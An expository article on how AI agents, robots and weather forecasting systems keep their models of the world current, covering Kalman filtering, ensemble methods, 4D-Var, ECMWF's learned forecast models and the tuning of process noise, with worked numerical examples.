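# Keeping an AI agent's world model up to date as the world changes

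## What an agent's world model is and how it goes out of date

A world model is the part of an AI agent that represents the present state of its surroundings and predicts how they respond to the agent's actions. An agent here is any system that observes, acts and observes again, such as a robot arm, a drone or a program that navigates web pages. It can use a world model to test a plan before carrying it out. The idea predates AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts how the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and tests alternatives on it. Early AI programs used hand-built models to answer questions about toy blocks on a table, but these models did not scale to messier settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that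 "the world is its own best model". Interest in world models returned with neural networks, which can learn them from experience.

Part of Brooks's complaint still holds, because a model of the world can go out of date. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) argues that a language model trained years ago can still answer questions about quantum mechanics, but a fixed model of physical systems will struggle because machines, rooms and roads keep changing.

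### A robot and a pallet

Suppose a warehouse robot maps a pallet at the end of an aisle on Monday, and overnight someone moves the pallet with a forklift. On Tuesday the robot plans a route around the pallet's old position, and the pallet may now block that route. Such moves are routine in warehouses. *POCD* (2022), a paper on robot mapping, uses the term "semi-static" for places that mostly stay the same but where objects, such as pallets and boxes, change position between one robot visit and the next. *POV-SLAM* (2023) presents recordings from a working plant of 100 by 80 metres, where objects changed position over four months. Such changes are most dangerous where the robot can't see them. In *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators*, Qian, Du and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot may not notice a change behind a blind corner until it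 is very close.

The *state* is the set of facts about the world at one moment that matter for what happens next: where the pallet stands, where the robot is, how fast it is rolling. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes over time and in response to actions. If the robot gets a command to drive two metres, it ends up two metres further on; if nobody touches the pallet, it stays where it is. An *observation* is whatever the sensors deliver, such as a camera image or a distance reading, and it is nearly always partial and noisy. Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026), in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, put all of this into two equations. With the letters changed for easier reading, they are:

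$$s_{\text{next}} = f(s, a, d) \quad \text{and} \quad y = h(s, e)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s_{\text{next}}$ is the state one step later, $a$ is the command, $y$ is the observation, and $d$ and $e$ are random disturbances. The function $f$ is the dynamics, and $h$ is the *observation operator*, which gives what a sensor should read in each state.

The robot never has direct access to $s$, so it has to work with an estimate, which comes in two common forms. One is a *belief state*, a probability distribution over possible states, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. The robot's belief state might assign a 90 per cent probability to the pallet still being in the aisle and 10 per cent to its being gone. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the classical update as a function of the old belief, the action taken and the new observation.

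Qian and colleagues give every object on their robot's map a value between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the mapped object is still valid. Two counts, α and β, determine both this estimate, α/(α+β), and its uncertainty. Counts of 9 and 1 give 0.9, as do counts of 90 and 10, but the larger counts give about a ninth of the variance, so one odd observation moves the estimate much less. The value normally rises when the camera finds the object where the map has it, and falls when the object is missing or doesn't match the map. If the value drops below a threshold, the robot treats the object as changed and rebuilds that part of the map.

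The other form is the *latent state*, the vector of numbers in which a learned world model encodes the state of the world. Its entries have no labels such as "pallet". In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of how such models fail, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that we should not assume the latent state equals the physical one. The latent state is a compressed summary of past observations, and it can keep enough information to predict rewards well but lose the information needed to tell a safe action from an unsafe one.

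### Forecast, observation, correction

An agent keeps its estimate current by repeatedly predicting what it will observe and using the actual observation to correct the estimate. Suppose a robot's model places a pallet 5.0 metres ahead, and the robot is commanded to drive 2.0 metres towards it. The model predicts that the distance sensor will then read 3.0 metres, but it reads 3.3. The observation minus the prediction, here +0.3 metres, is called the *innovation*. The robot then adds a fraction of the innovation to its estimate. If it adds half, the corrected distance is 3.15 metres, and the next prediction starts from there. This fraction, called the *gain*, should depend on how reliable the model and the sensor are, and the Kalman filter is the standard method for calculating it.

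The same subtraction works on latent states. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) encodes the new camera image as a vector, subtracts the vector the model predicted, and calls the result the residual.

Dreamer agents, which learn a world model and then practise inside it, have the loop built into their network. Oh (2026) explains in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that the model's state combines a memory that summarises the past with a latent vector for the present moment. The network produces two versions of this vector. It computes the prior from the memory alone and the posterior from both the memory and the new image. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the paper behind the second Dreamer, describes the prior as an attempt to predict the posterior without access to the current image. The prior is therefore a forecast, and the posterior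 is a corrected estimate. Dreamer has no explicit gain. Training determines how much the network relies on its memory and how much on the image, and there is no setting to adjust when one of them becomes less reliable.

### What happens without the correction

An agent has no observations of the future when it plans, so it has to rely on predictions. When a Dreamer agent practises, it encodes one real observation, then uses only the prior, feeding each predicted state back in to get the next. This chain of predictions, made without new observations, is called an *open-loop rollout*.

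Errors in such a chain build on each other. If the starting estimate is off by 1 centimetre and each step doubles the error it inherits, the estimate is off by 1.28 metres after seven steps.

The general version allows for a model that also makes a fresh mistake at every step. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that if each single prediction is off by at most $\epsilon$, and the true dynamics can stretch the gap between two states by at most a factor $L$ per step, then a rollout that starts from the correct state is off after $k$ steps by at most

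$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 2$, the bound after seven steps is 1.27, nearly the same as before. With $L = 1$ it is only 0.07, and with $L = 0.5$ it never reaches 0.02, however long the rollout. The formula gives a worst case, which depends heavily on $L$. Old errors fade if the dynamics bring nearby states closer together, but if the dynamics push them apart, even an excellent model is accurate for only a limited number of steps.

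How many steps ahead a model can predict reliably depends on the system. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which studies learned models for quadrotor drones, compares a model's error when it gets the true past states at every step with its error when it gets its own predictions. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2.1 on sixteen robot tasks that take between 16 and 53 control steps. With five-step rollouts, the model ranked actions reliably only five to ten steps ahead. The planner rarely completed a task when it relied only on predictions after the first image. Letting it observe the real outcome after each step helped only a little, and giving it nearby subgoals helped most. Fresh observations are therefore necessary, but they may not be enough when a model can't plan far enough ahead.

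The moved pallet is a worse case than a slow build-up because the estimate is already wrong by metres when the rollout begins, and even perfect dynamics will carry that error forward. A planner can make things worse because it searches for the action with the best predicted outcome, and an action may look best because the model is wrong about it.

### Three faults with one symptom

Any one of three changes could have produced the same innovation of 0.3 metres. Somebody may have pushed the pallet 0.3 metres further away. A drive motor may have weakened, so that the robot covered 1.7 metres instead of 2.0. Or a passing trolley may have knocked the sensor, which now reads 0.3 metres too long.

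The remedies are very different. When the pallet has moved, the robot should correct only its estimate of the state, because the floor, motors and camera still work as before. Its old belief about the pallet was right when formed but is now *stale*.

For the weak motor, correcting the state helps for a moment and then the error returns with the next drive. What needs to change is the model of the dynamics, or else the commands. Such faults are common: Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, lists worn actuators, shifted payloads and stiffened joints. Li and colleagues worked with a real robot arm whose base joint had an offset that no joint sensor registered, so that the arm missed its targets by about 36 millimetres. They left the world model's weights untouched, estimated the offset from the residuals and altered the commands to cancel it, which brought the miss down to between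 3 and 5 millimetres. (Wang and colleagues would file a case like this under execution, because the arm did not carry out the action the model had assumed. From the planner's side it comes to the same thing: a command no longer has the effect that the model predicts.)

The knocked sensor needs recalibration, which repairs the observation operator. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) writes the image as a function of the physical state and the camera's parameters, so if only the camera moves, the image changes but the right action stays the same. A robot that changes its map in this situation will record a new position for a pallet that hasn't moved. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) reports that even a slight bump to the camera makes robot policies perform considerably worse.

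Wang and colleagues list more possible causes of a gap between prediction and observation, including late sensor data and actions the robot didn't carry out as proposed. They warn that if an agent attributes every gap to its model, it will corrupt its later updates. The size of the gap is also an unreliable signal. Li and colleagues note that a weakened actuator can lower the total prediction error, because a robot that moves less is easier to predict.

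*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm such changes do by running fourteen robot policies through 8,000 pairs of simulated episodes. Both episodes in a pair began with identical actions, then one thing changed mid-task in one episode but not in the other. Every policy did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Moving the target or the destination lowered performance by 21.2 to 52.4 points, and camera and sensor changes lowered it by 13.3 to 49.7, while placing an obstacle in the path never lowered it by more than 8.3. Faults like the moved pallet and the knocked camera were therefore the more harmful ones in these tests, but none of the eight kinds of change altered the dynamics, so the tests did not cover a fault like the weak motor.

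Five of the policies in the same study predict the future as well as choose actions. As a group, they did neither better nor worse than those that go more directly from images and instructions to actions. The policies differ in size and training, so the comparison isn't clean, but having a predictive model evidently isn't enough to protect a policy. Some policies also choose several actions at once and carry them all out before looking again, so they keep executing actions chosen for a scene that has since changed. Zhang and colleagues varied how often the policies looked, but the loss persisted at every setting they tried.

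### Language-model agents

The world model in an agent built on a large language model can be located only loosely. Oh calls language models *implicit* world models because their knowledge of how things usually go is spread through the network's weights, with no separate dynamics function that one could run forward. The agent's information about the present is mostly in the text the model is working from (its context) and in any notes or memory files the agent keeps.

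*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) illustrates that second part. In the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot, and one test reversed the robot's axes of movement. In its notes at the fifth call of one episode, the model wrote that its estimate of forward and back had been the wrong way round, and it revised the estimate after observing the view from the wrist camera. The notes record a forecast, an observation and a correction. The paper describes this as evidence of a spatial correction, not proof that the model had worked out the full change.

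The part of the world model stored in the weights can also fail. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained to give directions in Manhattan. Its routes were nearly perfect, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1 per cent of the streets at random. That model had learned only directions, and a current general-purpose model with a live map might reroute without trouble. Written notes, unlike Qian and colleagues' map, give no sign of their age unless someone adds a date or a degree of confidence, so the line "pallet in aisle 3" reads the same after a month as after a minute.

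That leaves three questions for both robots and language-model agents. How should an agent correct its world model when an observation conflicts with it? How can it tell when the conflict is more than ordinary noise, and find out what has changed? And how can a person overseeing the agent tell that it is acting on an outdated model? A route around a pallet that was moved after Monday still looks sensible to anyone using Monday's map.

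## How weather forecasters correct a running model with observations

Weather forecasters have decades of practice in correcting a running model. Their models represent the atmosphere as temperatures, winds, pressures and humidities at points on a grid, and compute how these will change. Without correction, a model soon departs from the real weather. Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, in *From space to forecast*, write that its forecasts would then get worse until they were little better than the local climate average. Forecasters correct the model through *data assimilation*, which combines its forecast with new observations to better estimate the present state. They call the corrected estimate the *analysis*, and start the next forecast from it.

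### Why overwriting the model fails

Most of the numbers in a weather model have no corresponding measurement, so replacing numbers with measured ones wherever possible would leave most of them uncorrected. In a lecture at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Isaksen (2013) said that 11 to 13 million observations were used twice a day at the time to correct 80 million variables.

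Many instruments also measure something that the model doesn't contain. *GraphDOP* (2024), a paper from ECMWF, gives the example of infrared sounders on satellites, which measure the radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere. That radiation depends on temperature and several other variables at once, so forecasters can't use a reading to overwrite a single number in the model. Instead, they use an observation operator, which takes the model's temperatures, humidities and clouds and computes the radiation that the instrument should register. They can then subtract this prediction from the reading.

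Measurements are noisy too, so overwriting the forecast with them discards whatever it had right. Even an accurate measurement can make the forecast worse if it doesn't fit the values around it. Over most of the globe, winds and pressures are close to balance. If a forecaster raises the pressure at one point without adjusting the winds, the model produces large, spurious waves as it returns to balance. Lewis Fry Richardson ran into this kind of problem in the first attempt at a numerical forecast, which he published in 1922. He calculated by hand how the weather at two points in central Europe would change over six hours. Because his starting winds and pressures were out of balance, he got a pressure change of 145 millibars, roughly a hundred times too large.

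### The Kalman update for one number

Suppose a model forecasts 20.0 °C for a town at noon, and the thermometer there reads 23.0 °C. Neither is exact. From past performance, the forecast's errors have a variance of 4 (a typical error of 2 degrees) and the thermometer's a variance of 1 (a typical error of 1 degree). The analysis should lie somewhere between the two values. Writing $\bar s$ for the forecast, $y$ for the observation and $\hat s$ for the analysis,

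$$\hat s = \bar s + K\,(y - \bar s).$$

The term in brackets is the innovation, and $K$ is the gain. With $K = 0$ the thermometer reading has no effect, and with $K = 1$ it replaces the forecast.

The best gain is the one that leaves the smallest expected error. Subtracting the true temperature from both sides shows that the analysis error is $(1-K)$ times the forecast error plus $K$ times the thermometer error. If both errors average zero and have nothing to do with each other, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

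$$\hat P = (1-K)^2 P + K^2 R.$$

Here $P$ is the forecast's variance, $R$ the observation's and $\hat P$ the analysis's. Setting the derivative with respect to $K$ to zero gives $-2(1-K)P + 2KR = 0$, and therefore

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}.$$

With $P = 4$ and $R = 1$, the gain is 0.8. The analysis is 20.0 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 22.4 °C, and its variance is 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.8. Overwriting the forecast with the thermometer reading would have given a variance of 1, so including the forecast improves the estimate even though its variance is four times the thermometer's.

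Rudolf Kalman published the Kalman filter in 1960. It alternates this update with a forecast step, during which the uncertainty grows again. Suppose the model carries the temperature forward unchanged, and model error adds a variance of 3.2 before the next reading. The forecast variance then returns to 4 and the gain to 0.8. If someone wrongly set the added variance to zero, the gain would drop below 0.1 by the tenth reading and keep falling until new readings hardly affected the estimate, a failure called filter divergence. The arithmetic wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the formula for $\hat P$ doesn't contain the innovation. For example, a reading of 40 °C would leave the same variance of 0.8 as a reading of 23 °C.

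### Correcting what no sensor measured

The Kalman update can also correct quantities that no sensor has measured, which matters more for a partly observed world than the averaging does. Take a trolley rolling down a warehouse aisle, with a robot estimating its position and its velocity. At first the two estimates have unrelated errors, each with a variance of 2. The robot then forecasts one second ahead by adding the velocity to the position. The new position error is the old position error plus the velocity error, so its variance is 2 + 2 = 4. It also has a component in common with the velocity error, and the *covariance*, which measures how far two errors vary together, is 2. The forecast's uncertainty is now a matrix:

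$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

A sensor measures the position with a variance of 1, and nothing measures the velocity. The variance of the innovation is 4 + 1 = 5. Each quantity's gain is its covariance with the predicted reading divided by 5, so the gain is 4/5 = 0.8 for position and 2/5 = 0.4 for velocity. If the sensor puts the trolley 3 metres further along than forecast, the robot moves its position estimate forward by 2.4 metres. It also raises its velocity estimate by 1.2 metres per second, because a trolley that is ahead of its forecast has probably been rolling faster than the robot estimated. The velocity's variance falls from 2 to 1.2.

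For any number of quantities the same rule reads

$$K = P H^{T} (H P H^{T} + R)^{-1},$$

where the matrix $H$ is the observation operator, here simply (1 0) because the sensor registers position and nothing else.

Weather forecasting depends on indirect corrections, in which an observation of one quantity changes the estimates of others. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested this in *XiChen*, a learned system that assimilates observations and then forecasts from the result. They raised a satellite reading by 5 kelvin at a single point near Typhoon Doksuri and compared the analyses with and without the change. Raising the reading in a temperature-sensitive channel made the analysis warmer around that point and also changed the winds there. Raising it in a moisture-sensitive channel made the analysis drier. They also left out whole types of observation, one at a time. Leaving out either of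 two sets of wind measurements increased the errors in every variable, not only in wind.

The indirect correction is only as accurate as the covariance. If the trolley had been stationary and somebody had picked it up and put it down 3 metres further on, the same arithmetic would wrongly add 1.2 metres per second to its estimated speed.

### The ensemble Kalman filter

For 80 million variables, the matrix $P$ has 6.4 quadrillion entries, and a full Kalman filter would have to carry all of them forward at every step. In 1994 Geir Evensen proposed replacing the matrix with an *ensemble*, a set of parallel model runs whose spread represents the uncertainty. An example with three runs and two towns shows how it works. Town A has a thermometer that reads 23.0 °C, again with a variance of 1, and Town B has no thermometer.

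1. Forecast each member. Every run starts from a slightly different state and may receive random disturbances on the way, to allow for errors in the model. Suppose the three runs arrive at 18, 20 and 22 °C in town A, and at 11, 12 and 13 °C in town B.
2. Estimate the covariances from the spread. The members' temperatures in town A have a variance of 4, and their covariance with those in town B is 2. The gains are therefore 4/5 = 0.8 for A and 2/5 = 0.4 for B.
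3. Update each member, using the difference between the thermometer reading and that member's own forecast for town A.

| Member | Town A, forecast | Town A, updated | Town B, forecast | Town B, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 22.0 | 11 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 22.4 | 12 | 13.2 |
| 3 | 22 | 22.8 | 13 | 13.4 |

The averages, 22.4 and 13.2, match those from the Kalman formula, but the spread is too small. The variance in town A is 0.16 instead of 0.8 because all three members moved towards the same reading as if the thermometer were exact. The usual fix is to add a different random error, with a variance of 1, to the reading for each member, which on average restores the missing 0.64. *Recursive Bayesian Filters for Data Assimilation* (Luo, 2009) also covers square-root filters, which set the spread by calculation instead of adding random errors.

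The method's weakness is its small ensemble. Forecasters typically run fewer than a hundred members for millions of variables, so some unrelated quantities will appear related by chance, and a thermometer reading in London may change the model's temperature for Lima. To prevent this, forecasters shrink the estimated covariances towards zero as the distance between two places grows, which is called *localisation*. They also widen the ensemble's spread, which is called *inflation*, because small ensembles tend to understate the uncertainty.

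### 4D-Var

Four-dimensional variational assimilation, or *4D-Var*, works on a stretch of time instead of a single moment. The aim is to find the starting state from which the model's trajectory passes as close as possible to all the observations in a time window, without straying too far from the earlier forecast. The measure of closeness is a cost function:

$$J(s_0) = \tfrac12 (s_0 - \bar s_0)^{T} P^{-1} (s_0 - \bar s_0) + \tfrac12 \sum_{t=0}^{T} \big(y_t - h(s_t)\big)^{T} R^{-1} \big(y_t - h(s_t)\big)$$

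The unknown is $s_0$, the state at the start of the window, and $\bar s_0$ is the forecast of it. The dynamics determine the later states through $s_{t+1} = f(s_t)$. The first term grows as the starting state departs from the forecast. The observation operator $h$ converts each state into a predicted reading, and the sum grows as these predictions depart from the observations $y_t$. The inverse covariances $P^{-1}$ and $R^{-1}$ give less weight to a misfit where the errors are usually large. The superscript $T$ marks a transposed vector, and the $T$ above the sum is the last time step.

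For the town with one thermometer reading, the function shrinks to $(s-20)^2/8 + (23-s)^2/2$. Its minimum is at 22.4, the same value as before.

Unlike a single update, a time window lets the dynamics link measured quantities to unmeasured ones. Suppose two position readings, a second apart, put a trolley at 2.0 and then 3.5 metres. Only a speed near 1.5 metres per second can bring a trajectory close to both, so minimising $J$ corrects the speed even if $P$ contains no covariance between speed and position. An observation late in the window also corrects the estimate of the state at the start.

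There are millions of variables, so the computer can't try every starting state and instead searches for the minimum step by step. It runs the model through the window from the current guess and records the misfit to each observation. It then runs a second program, the *adjoint*, backwards through the window to calculate how a small change in each starting value would alter $J$. The computer uses this to adjust the guess, and repeats the cycle until the improvement becomes negligible.

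Programmers had to put great effort into writing and maintaining the adjoint alongside the physics model. The software that trains a neural network can already compute such derivatives, and Wang, Ni and colleagues use it in place of a hand-written adjoint. A learned world model could have this part of 4D-Var with almost no extra programming.

With linear dynamics, Gaussian (bell-shaped) errors and the same covariances, 4D-Var and the Kalman filter reach the same estimate at the end of the window. The choice between 4D-Var and an ensemble filter therefore depends mostly on their approximations and how much computation they need. An ensemble filter only requires running the model, roughly once per member, and the runs can happen in parallel. It also produces new covariances every cycle, which differ between a calm day and a storm, though a small ensemble gives only rough estimates of them.

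4D-Var must run forwards and backwards many times in sequence, and in Isaksen's account the assimilation took as much computing power as the ten-day forecast. It also needs to be given the covariances at the start of the window, and *GraphDOP* notes that observation operators, bias corrections for each instrument and a representation of the model's own errors need careful specification too. In its basic form, 4D-Var treats the dynamics as exact throughout the window and returns a single best state with no ready measure of its uncertainty. Several forecasting centres now combine the two methods, using an ensemble to supply covariances to a variational scheme.

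Meteorologists first adjusted their charts by hand, and early computer schemes interpolated between stations. In 1963 Lev Gandin introduced optimal interpolation, which weights forecast and observations much as the Kalman update does but takes its covariances from fixed statistics, so the weights don't change with the weather. Yoshikazu Sasaki had proposed a variational method in 1958, which François-Xavier Le Dimet and Olivier Talagrand extended to four dimensions in 1986 using tools from optimal control. ECMWF adopted the four-dimensional method, 4D-Var, in 1997, three years after Evensen's paper on ensembles.

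### What ECMWF does today

ECMWF receives about 800 million observations a day. After quality control, around 60 million of them, mostly from some 90 satellite instruments, are available to its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), according to Modigliani and colleagues. The main assimilation windows last 12 hours, from 09:00 to 21:00 and from 21:00 to 09:00 universal time. In 2024, according to *GraphDOP*, each window used more than 20 million observations to produce an analysis with a grid spacing of about 9 kilometres and 137 vertical levels. AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF’s key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS* (2026) describes a May 2026 upgrade that introduced fully coupled assimilation of atmosphere and ocean. With this coupling, ocean measurements can also correct the model's estimate of the air above.

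The analysis is still several hours old before anyone can use it. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Google DeepMind's latest forecast model, calculates the delay. Global analyses cover times six hours apart. Each uses observations from up to three hours after the time it covers, then takes about three more hours to produce. The 06:00 analysis therefore appears at about 12:00 and remains the newest until about 18:00, so the newest analysis is always between 6 and 12 hours out of date.

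WeatherNext 3 partly offsets the delay by also using satellite images about an hour old, and it issues a new forecast every hour. It still needs the conventional analysis as its base. At 14:00, for instance, it combines images up to 13:00 with the 06:00 analysis, which a short IFS forecast has carried forward to 08:00. The hourly restarts help mainly at short range and for fast-changing variables such as rainfall.

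ECMWF's own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), also depends on data assimilation. ECMWF put it into operation on 25 February 2025 and added an ensemble version on 1 July. It produces a 15-day forecast in minutes, and *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (ECMWF, 2026) reports medium-range errors 5 to 15 per cent below those of the IFS for most variables. The AIFS uses a neural network to compute how the atmosphere changes, but Dance (2025) points out that both systems have to start from an analysis that data assimilation produces. In April 2026, *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) still listed a "hard dependency" on 4D-Var and its counterparts for land and ocean.

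There is reason to think that forecasts have more to gain from a better estimate of the starting state than from a better model. The same ECMWF presentation cites an estimate by George Craig that better models could extend useful forecasts by one to two days, and better starting conditions by four to five. The same XiChen forecast model gave skilful forecasts for 10.25 days when started from ERA5, ECMWF's detailed reconstruction of past weather, and for 8.75 days when started from XiChen's own analysis. The American operational system reached 8.25 days. Because ERA5 also served as the truth in the scoring, the gap of a day and a half probably overstates the benefit of a better analysis.

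### Forecasting straight from observations

ECMWF researchers are also testing whether a network can forecast without a separate analysis. The main model in their project, Artificial Intelligence – Direct Observation Prediction (AI-DOP), is GraphDOP. One reason for the project is that the 4D-Var behind ERA5 used less than 5 per cent of the available observations, so training a network on ERA5 leaves out the rest.

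GraphDOP receives 12 hours of raw observations and predicts those of the next 12. An encoder links each reading to the nearest of 40,320 points on a global grid, where the network builds a latent state. A second component advances this state, now in steps of three hours. A decoder then predicts from it what any type of instrument should read at any place and time. Boucher and colleagues describe the three parts as learned versions of data assimilation, the forecast model and the observation operators. *Learning from nature* (2025) states the project's central assumption that a network can predict a future reading only if it develops an internal model of the conditions that the reading depends on. In that sense, GraphDOP is a learned world model like Dreamer's, but without actions.

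GraphDOP's published scores are strong near the ground. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues compared it with the IFS at the same resolution in *AI-DOP*, using forecasts for June 2022 over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. At the start of the forecast, GraphDOP's typical error for temperature two metres above the ground was 1.8 kelvin, against 2.4 for the IFS, and it remained more accurate until day four. For wind at ten metres, it was more accurate for all ten days. Higher up, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, and then the IFS did better. In the April 2026 presentation, GraphDOP beats the IFS in the upper air at 12 hours, but its errors still grow faster after that.

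One summer month is limited evidence, and errors were larger in winter months. The scoring also used weather station readings and other direct measurements, which GraphDOP is trained to predict. Still, an error 0.6 kelvin smaller than a mature physics model's is notable for a network that has never received an analysis.

Unlike every method described above, GraphDOP carries no forecast over from one window to the next, so a measurement from before its input window can't influence the result. In a Kalman filter, the forecast preserves that older information. ECMWF's researchers now plan to feed an earlier forecast back into GraphDOP, which would give the learned system its own loop of forecast and correction.

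A prototype already runs every day and delivers its forecast ten minutes after the last observations arrive. The team says it has yet to solve several problems, including how to handle the loss of an instrument and the arrival of new satellites. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that a related model, AIFS-DOP, reconstructed the weather from 1981 to 2022 in one working day. It reproduced the large-scale patterns well but made hurricanes too weak and dry regions too humid, and ECMWF intends to keep conventional reconstructions as the trusted foundation. In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has supported a similar system, *OCELOT* (2026).

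### Where the analogy with agents breaks

A weather forecast doesn't alter the weather, but a robot's commands partly determine what it observes next, so its forecasts have to include those commands. A robot's choices can also keep it from discovering its errors. Forecasters can compare every forecast with what happened. But if a robot's map shows a pallet blocking an aisle, the robot takes another aisle and never checks whether the pallet is still there, even if someone moved it weeks ago.

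Forecasters also plan what they will observe. Space agencies decide years ahead what to launch, and ECMWF starts using new data on set dates. *New observations April* (2026), in the ECMWF Newsletter, lists 10 June 2026 for cloud radar data from the EarthCARE satellite and 23 June for data from an infrared instrument on a Chinese satellite. Researchers measure an instrument's value by making forecasts with and without its data. A robot's camera, by contrast, points wherever its current task requires, and large parts of the warehouse may go unobserved for days. One observation there also can't make up for many others, because finding one pallet in its place reveals little about the next. A weather reading carries information about neighbouring regions because air flows between them.

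A Kalman update takes a weighted average, which is reasonable for temperatures, because 22.4 °C is a plausible value between 20 and 23, but can fail for an object that has moved. Suppose the map has a pallet at 5 metres and the camera finds it at 25. A gain of 0.8 would put it at 21 metres, where there is no pallet. The robot instead has to decide whether the old entry still holds, as Qian and colleagues' robot does when an object's value drops below the threshold. Forecasters have a milder version of this problem with hurricanes, because averaging two runs that place the storm differently produces a smeared storm weaker than either. A Kalman update is even harder to apply to a language-model agent's notes, because a sentence in a memory file usually has no variance or covariance from which to compute a gain.

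The deepest difference is that the physical laws behind a weather model don't change, whereas a robot's dynamics can. The equations of a physics-based weather model follow from the conservation of momentum, energy and mass, together with the gas law, as Luo sets out. The computer versions are imperfect because the grid is too coarse for some processes, but the underlying laws stay the same. A robot's motor can weaken overnight, and correcting the state alone won't account for that. Luo notes that an unknown parameter can be treated as an additional, unobserved part of the state. The motor's strength would then be corrected through its covariance with position, just as the trolley's velocity was. This helps only with faults for which someone has provided a parameter.

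Because the physics of weather doesn't change, forecasters can also run today's model on decades of past weather and compare the results with what instruments measured. The differences let them estimate how large the model's and the sensors' errors usually are. The numbers 4 and 1 in the thermometer example would come from such a comparison. A robot that started work last week, in a building where the shelves have since moved, has no long record it can use this way.

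## Setting how much to trust the model and how much the observations

Without a long record of past errors, an engineer installing a robot often has to guess the two variances that determine the gain. A bad guess can leave the robot with an estimate that new observations hardly change.

### How an estimator comes to ignore new observations

Suppose a robot estimates the distance, in centimetres, between a pallet and a mark on the floor. The engineer assumes that the pallet never moves, so the model carries the estimate forward unchanged and adds no variance. The starting estimate is 0 with a variance of 1, and the sensor's errors also have a variance of 1. The Kalman update then averages the starting estimate and all the readings with equal weight, and after $n$ readings the estimate's variance is $1/(n+1)$.

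After 99 readings near 0, the estimate is about 0 and its variance is 0.01. Then a forklift nudges the pallet to 10 cm. The gain for the next reading is 0.01/(0.01 + 1), or about 0.01, so a reading of 10 moves the estimate by only 0.1 cm. After 50 such readings, the estimate is 500/150, or about 3.3 cm. The estimate takes 100 readings to get halfway to the true position and 900 to get within a centimetre of it.

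Meanwhile the computed variance keeps falling. After the 50 readings it implies a typical error of 0.08 cm, but the actual error is 6.7 cm. This is *filter divergence*, which *Adaptive covariance inflation in the ensemble Kalman filter by Gaussian scale mixtures* (Raanes, Bocquet and Carrassi, 2019) defines as an actual error far larger than the filter's covariance implies. The paper notes that in a linear system like this one, divergence needs an outside cause, such as a wrong setting. Here the cause is the assumption that the pallet never moves.

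### Process noise

The usual protection is *process noise*, a variance $Q$ that the forecast step adds to allow for changes the model doesn't predict. The forecast variance is then the previous analysis variance plus $Q$. After a while, the growth in each forecast balances the reduction in each update:

$$P = \frac{PR}{P+R} + Q$$

With $R = 1$ and $Q = 0.1$, the solution is $P = 0.37$, and the gain settles at 0.37/1.37 = 0.27. Each reading after the nudge now removes 27 per cent of the remaining error, leaving about 0.4 cm after ten readings.

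The price is a less precise estimate while nothing changes. The variance settles at 0.27 instead of falling to 0.01, so the typical error is about 0.5 cm instead of 0.1. (If the pallet really does stand still, the true error variance is 0.16, because the filter allows for movement that never happens. That is still some sixteen times worse.) Other values of $Q$ give other compromises:

| Process noise per step | Gain at the time of the nudge | Error left after ten readings (cm) |
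|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01, still falling | 9.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 7.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.62 | under 0.001 |

None of these rows suits a pallet that stands still for months and then moves all at once, because process noise describes a quantity that changes a little at every step. Setting the noise high makes the estimate jitter while the pallet is still, and setting it low makes the estimate slow to catch up after a forklift moves the pallet. Engineers face a similar choice between fast and slow adaptation when they update a learned model's weights.

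Particle filters, which represent the belief state with many weighted guesses, can fail in the same way. The tutorial *Particle Filters* lists as one cause a process model that omits some possible changes. If the model has no rule by which a pallet can leave its bay, no guess will put the pallet where it is now. Another cause is setting the sensor noise too low, because the filter then treats ordinary readings as near impossible and discards correct guesses. The easiest remedy is to restart the filter with fresh guesses, but something first has to detect the divergence.

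### Why small ensembles understate their uncertainty

An ensemble filter can diverge even if the engineer has set both noise variances correctly, partly because a small ensemble underestimates the analysis variance on average. If the true forecast variance is 4 and the sensor variance is 1, the correct analysis variance is 0.8. But the filter has to estimate the forecast variance from the ensemble, and small ensembles give scattered estimates. If the estimate is 1 half the time and 7 the other half, it is right on average, but the resulting analysis variances are 0.5 and 0.875, which average 0.69. Underestimating the forecast variance lowers the analysis variance more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

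Chance correlations make this worse. In an ensemble of 50 members, two unrelated quantities have an average squared correlation of 1/49. An exact measurement of one therefore reduces the estimated variance of the other by about 2 per cent, even though the two are unrelated. A weather centre uses millions of measurements, so these false reductions add up.

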